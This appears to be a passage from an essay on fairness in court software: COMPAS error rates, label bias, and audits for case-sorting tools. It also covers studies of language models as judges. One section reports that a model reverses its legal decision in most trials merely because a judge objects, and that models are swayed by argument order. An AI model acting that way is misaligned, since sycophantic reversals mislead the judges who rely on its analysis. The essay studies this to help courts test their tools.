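This follows from arithmetic. For every correct flag there are (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* wrong ones, and dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of sound cases gives *f*. If two groups have the same *v* and *s* but a different *p*, their *f* must differ unless the sorter's flags are never wrong.

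### The dispute over COMPAS

Chouldechova wanted to settle an argument about COMPAS, the risk-scoring program in the Loomis case. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly flagged Black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants had received low scores more often than Black defendants.

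Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score meant the same thing for both groups. ProPublica's own figures largely support this. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reports that, of the defendants the program predicted would reoffend, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants did.

Both sides calculated correctly. In the data Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those rates, equally reliable high scores had to come with unequal error rates. According to the equation, if COMPAS had flagged the same share of reoffenders in both groups, false flags would still have been roughly 1.4 times as common among Black defendants who did not reoffend as among white defendants who did not. The rest of the gap arose because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders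 than of white reoffenders.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made a mistake in building its dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Chouldechova processed the data the same way, so her two reoffending rates are probably too high as well. The mistake hardly changed the rates of false flags and missed reoffenders, so the original complaint still holds.

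Later work has mostly made the conflict look worse. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) reviews proofs that when groups differ in their underlying rates, any two of three popular standards conflict: flagging equal shares of each group, making equal errors, and giving scores that mean the same for everyone. However, *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that a rule can achieve both equal errors and equally reliable flags if people change their behaviour in response to it. For example, if Southside's debt buyers knew that the court would catch bad paperwork, they might fix it, and the difference between the districts would shrink. The paper proves that such a rule exists but doesn't show that a court could find it.

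### Choosing a measure and testing it

A high COMPAS score can lead a judge to detain a defendant, while a flag in a debt court gets the defendant a more careful review, so the worst error is different in each case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal rates of false flags matter most for detention, while equal rates of missed cases may matter most for a screen that triggers a second look. That seems right for a debt court, although a plaintiff with sound papers could fairly object to waiting longer because of where the defendant lives.

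Equal rates would still leave 120 missed cases in Southside and 30 in Northside. A court that cares about the number of people wrongly judged could spend more of its audit hours in Southside without changing the sorter.

Checking whether the rates are equal takes a lot of time if the court relies on random audits. Suppose 4% of claims are defective in both districts, and the sorter catches 85% of them in Northside but only 60% in Southside. To have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, the court would need to audit about 1,500 quick-track claims from each district, which would take about 1,300 extra hours.

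A cheaper test is to copy 60 files without defects from each district, put a defect into each copy, and see how many the sorter flags. Sixty files per district would usually be enough to show a difference as large as 85% against 60%. This would add to the name-swapping test in Los Angeles, which compared only overall accuracy. Invented defects may be easier to find than real ones, so the court should model them on defects from its audits.

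### Who gets the short review

A case looks simple when nobody disputes it. If a defendant's lawyer files an answer arguing that the debt is too old, that is a good reason for the sorter to send the case to the full track. If the defendant never responds, no document in the file identifies the problem, even if the debt is just as old.

A sorter that treats disagreement as a sign of complexity will assign the shortest reviews to people who never answer or have no lawyer, although they depend most on the court to check the claim. Even if the vendor did not intend this, a model trained on how long past cases took will probably learn to do it, because contested cases take longer.

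A court can test for this with decided cases. It picks 100 defective claims in which a lawyer filed an answer, removes the answer and everything that refers to it, and runs the sorter again. If the sorter flagged 90 claims with the answer and only 60 without it, 30 of those defendants would have missed a full review without a lawyer.

The wording of a defence can also affect how the software sorts it. A tenant who writes "I told them the heat was broken and they never came" may have raised the same defence as a lawyer who cites the landlord's duty to keep the flat habitable. The court can write each defence both ways and check whether the software treats the two versions alike. The test should also include handwritten pages and bad scans, which the software may misread.

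Some people may be better off on the quick track. A worker owed two weeks' wages, for example, may prefer a decision this month to a more careful one in spring. So counting how many people without lawyers the sorter sends there isn't enough to show whether it is fair. The court should also fully review a random sample of their cases and count how many results would have changed.

### Learning from past rulings

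A sorter trained on a court's old decisions also picks up the court's mistakes. Suppose 400 of 10,000 past claims were defective, and the judges noticed the defect in only 80. A sorter trained to predict refusals might find all 80 and miss the other 320. Its recall would be 100% when measured against the court's records, even though it had found only 20% of the defective claims.

The mistakes can also affect some groups more than others. If judges used to check claims from one district more carefully than those from another, defective claims from the second will appear in the training data as sound ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list biased history, faulty measurement and thin data on some groups as sources of unfairness, and explain why leaving race out of the data doesn't remove its influence. A postcode can stand in for race, and so can age to some extent, because Black defendants in American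 criminal data tend to be younger than white ones. Leaving out a trait can also cause unfairness. Women reoffend less than men with similar records, so a formula that ignores sex may overstate women's risk.

Developers can remove whatever correlates with a protected trait from the data before training, or they can penalize the model for unequal errors during training. *The Pokémon Theorem* shows a limit to the first approach. If the true rate of the outcome differs between groups, removing every trace of group membership, both overall and among cases with the same outcome, also removes everything that helps to predict the outcome.

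To test the labels, the court can have experienced staff review a random sample of old files without seeing how the judge ruled. It then compares the sorter's results with both the staff's answers and the judges' rulings, separately for each group. If the sorter matches the rulings much more closely than it matches the staff's answers, it has mostly learned to imitate the judges.

Debt courts can avoid much of the problem. The tool in Los Angeles checks each file against written requirements, so it doesn't need to be trained on judges' past rulings. A tool like this can still misread a file, but it should not pick up the judges' habit of granting everything. Software that makes predictions about people has no such list of requirements to use, so it has to rely on past data.

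### Following the law without sympathy

An AI's first pass may leave out factors that judges consider even though the law doesn't count them. The best evidence comes from two experiments in which the law professor Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran gave language models the same files that American federal judges had read in earlier studies.

The first, *Judge AI*, used an appeal by a military officer convicted of helping others to commit war crimes. Half the files said he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and the other half said he mocked the tribunal. The researchers also varied whether the precedent supported the conviction. When the precedent supported it and the officer was remorseful, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, but only 40% of the judges did. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

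GPT-4o showed no sympathy effect even when told that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too. Its answers mentioned the officer's later good works but gave them no weight. In three of eight tests with other models that could read the whole file, the model was more lenient towards the sympathetic officer, and in one it was less lenient. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o missed the cues because it had received some documents only as summaries. But by their own account, the cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

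The second experiment used the car accident case. GPT-5 applied the legally correct state's law in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. This time, sympathy for one party or the other made no clear difference to the judges either. The cap on damages seems to have influenced them instead. Under the correct law, 46% of the judges should have applied the cap, but only 31% did, perhaps because they thought it unjust to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her damages.

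People disagree about whether the models' behaviour is a defect because they disagree about what judges should do. Some think a judge who goes easier on a remorseful officer treats the same conduct differently for a legally irrelevant reason, and that the next defendant may be just as sorry but worse at showing it. Others, known as legal realists, think judges should soften rules that would otherwise produce harsh or absurd results, and that the public accepts the law partly because judges do this.

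Posner and Saran lean towards the second view. They point out that GPT-4o decided the war crimes case much as law students had, and hardly anyone thinks students make better judges than judges do. But students could be worse at judging in general and still better at applying one precedent, which weakens the argument. Some of the judges' departures were also plain mistakes. Three of the 31 judges in the first experiment reached a result that contradicted their own reasons, and some in the second seem to have mixed up where the plaintiff lived. But one of the two legal tests in the accident case arguably left room for discretion, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been lawful.

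A court can test its own software without settling this. It can prepare pairs of files that differ in one fact that judges care about, such as a debtor's recent cancer diagnosis, and check whether that fact appears in the summary. If it does, the judge can decide how much weight to give it.

### Whether the better advocate wins

Richer parties usually have better lawyers, which helps them with human judges as well. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how much this advantage would help them with an AI judge.

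The researchers took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed, so either answer was defensible. Four language models of differing skill acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 short arguments, half for each side. Twenty versions of these and other models then acted as judges. Each judge read the facts and one argument from each side, written by different advocates, and named a winner. Because the advocates were assigned to sides at random, each advocate should have won about half the time if only the merits of the case mattered.

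The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The best advocate beat the worst 63% of the time before the most resistant judge and over 90% of the time before the least resistant. The large closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were generally harder to sway than the large open ones, which matters because courts may prefer open models for security.

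Good arguments should win more often than bad ones, so some of this is how courts are meant to work, but there are signs that merit doesn't explain all of it. Two law graduates compared pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100 of 180 comparisons. Like the AI judges, both ranked GPT-5.1 as the best advocate, but the AI judges ranked GPT-4o last and neither graduate did. The AI judges seem to respond to something that people with legal training don't notice or don't care about.

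Reversing the order in which the software read the two sides' arguments, which should have no legal bearing on who wins, changed the winner in 11% to 58% of tests. Even for the large closed models, the range was 11% to 18%.

Another of their tests gave the models an argument from only one side, much as happens in court when nobody answers a debt buyer's complaint. The models first decided each case from the facts alone, then decided it again with an argument for the side that had lost and no reply. The large closed models changed their answer in 7% to 19% of trials, and the open models in 72% to 93%.

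Models can also change their decisions simply because a judge objects. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw its earlier decision followed by an objection, it reversed that decision in 55% to 66% of trials, compared with 11% to 18% when it saw the argument without its earlier decision. So when a model apologizes and writes a new draft after a judge challenges the first, the judge learns very little about which draft was right.

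Suttle told Legal Futures in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”* that people can't treat these models as objective analysts of law or facts. The same may be true of human judges, but the study didn't test them, so it doesn't show that replacing a human first pass with an AI one would favour the rich more than courts already do. It also used only hard cases, where arguments matter most, and newer models may be harder to sway. AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor litigants, since a tenant can now get a competent argument written for free.

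The evidence about status itself is much weaker. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) asked five models to set damages for discrimination by an employer, collecting about ten answers per version of the case. The models set damages roughly one and a half to three times as high for a prestigious company as for an ordinary one. If that result holds up, wealth and fame can put a party at a disadvantage.

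A court can check its own tool by running each decided case twice, reversing the order of the arguments the second time, which costs almost nothing. It can then have someone rewrite the weaker side's argument in better prose, without adding facts or legal points, and run the case again. If many results change, the tool shouldn't propose outcomes in cases where only one side has a lawyer. If the result of a live case changes with the order of the arguments, that is a good reason to send the file to the full track.

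### Which judge gets the case

Many courts assign cases at random to prevent favouritism, and software that matches cases with judges weakens that protection even when no one means it to. It may learn that one judge closes debt claims quickly and send her more of them. If she is quick because she rarely looks for defects in the claims, debt buyers will get a favourable judge more often.

Sorting cases into tracks can also indirectly affect which judge hears a case. If three of a court's ten judges handle the quick track, a plaintiff who learns how to write a simple-looking complaint can improve the chance of getting one of those three.

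Unfair assignment of cases to judges is one of the easier problems to detect. Suppose a debt buyer files 1,000 claims in a court with ten judges. A fair lottery would give each judge about 100, and would rarely give any judge fewer than 75 or more than 125. A count of 150 would need an explanation. The reason may be legitimate, such as specialisation, in which case the court can keep the specialists and draw lots among them. The court should also look for plaintiffs who withdraw a claim and file it again after seeing which judge they got.

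Assigning judges by lottery also helps researchers, as in the bail studies that compared strict and lenient judges. If software picks the judge, a harsh result may reflect the judge or the kind of case the software sends to that judge, and it becomes much harder to tell which.

### What the public thinks

Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) asked Americans about judges who use AI tools. According to Ferrari and colleagues' summary of the study, Black participants rated such judges' legitimacy and the fairness of the procedure notably higher than White and Hispanic participants did. Ferrari and colleagues suggest that groups with a history of unfair treatment may see AI as a way to reduce judges' bias.

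That is a reasonable guess, and it casts doubt on the assumption that minorities would want AI kept out of court. But people can prefer AI because they distrust judges, without having any view on whether a particular tool works. COMPAS gave Black defendants good reason to ask whether a tool works. People's answers might also change if they learned that a sorter could determine how long a judge spends on their case, which courts aren't always legally required to tell them.

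A court could ask litigants after the ruling whether they felt that someone had considered their side. People who win tend to think the procedure was fair, so the court should compare the tracks separately for winners and losers. Defendants who never respond to a lawsuit probably won't respond to a survey either, so the survey is a poor substitute for the other tests.

### What a judge can repair

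A judge who reads the whole file can correct a mistaken flag, notice an argument that the summary left out, or discount a slick brief. If there is a hearing, she can ask the tenant about the heating. But she needs the time and a reason to look, and judges' changes don't always make the outcome fairer, as when judges departed from risk scores in ways that disadvantaged Black defendants.

She couldn't recognise other harms from the files she receives. She doesn't see the cases that went to a colleague, or know that the sorter learned from an old ruling to ignore a missing declaration. She also sees files one at a time, and unequal treatment shows up only when many are compared.

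Suppose one judge handles 1,000 quick-track claims from Northside in a year and another handles 1,000 from Southside. At the rates in the example, the sorter will miss a defect in about 3 of the Northside claims and 14 of the Southside claims. If quick review catches 5% of these, neither judge will notice any in a typical year. Both could honestly report that the sorter seems to work well. The Southside judge could not know that she had signed about four times as many wrong judgments as her colleague.
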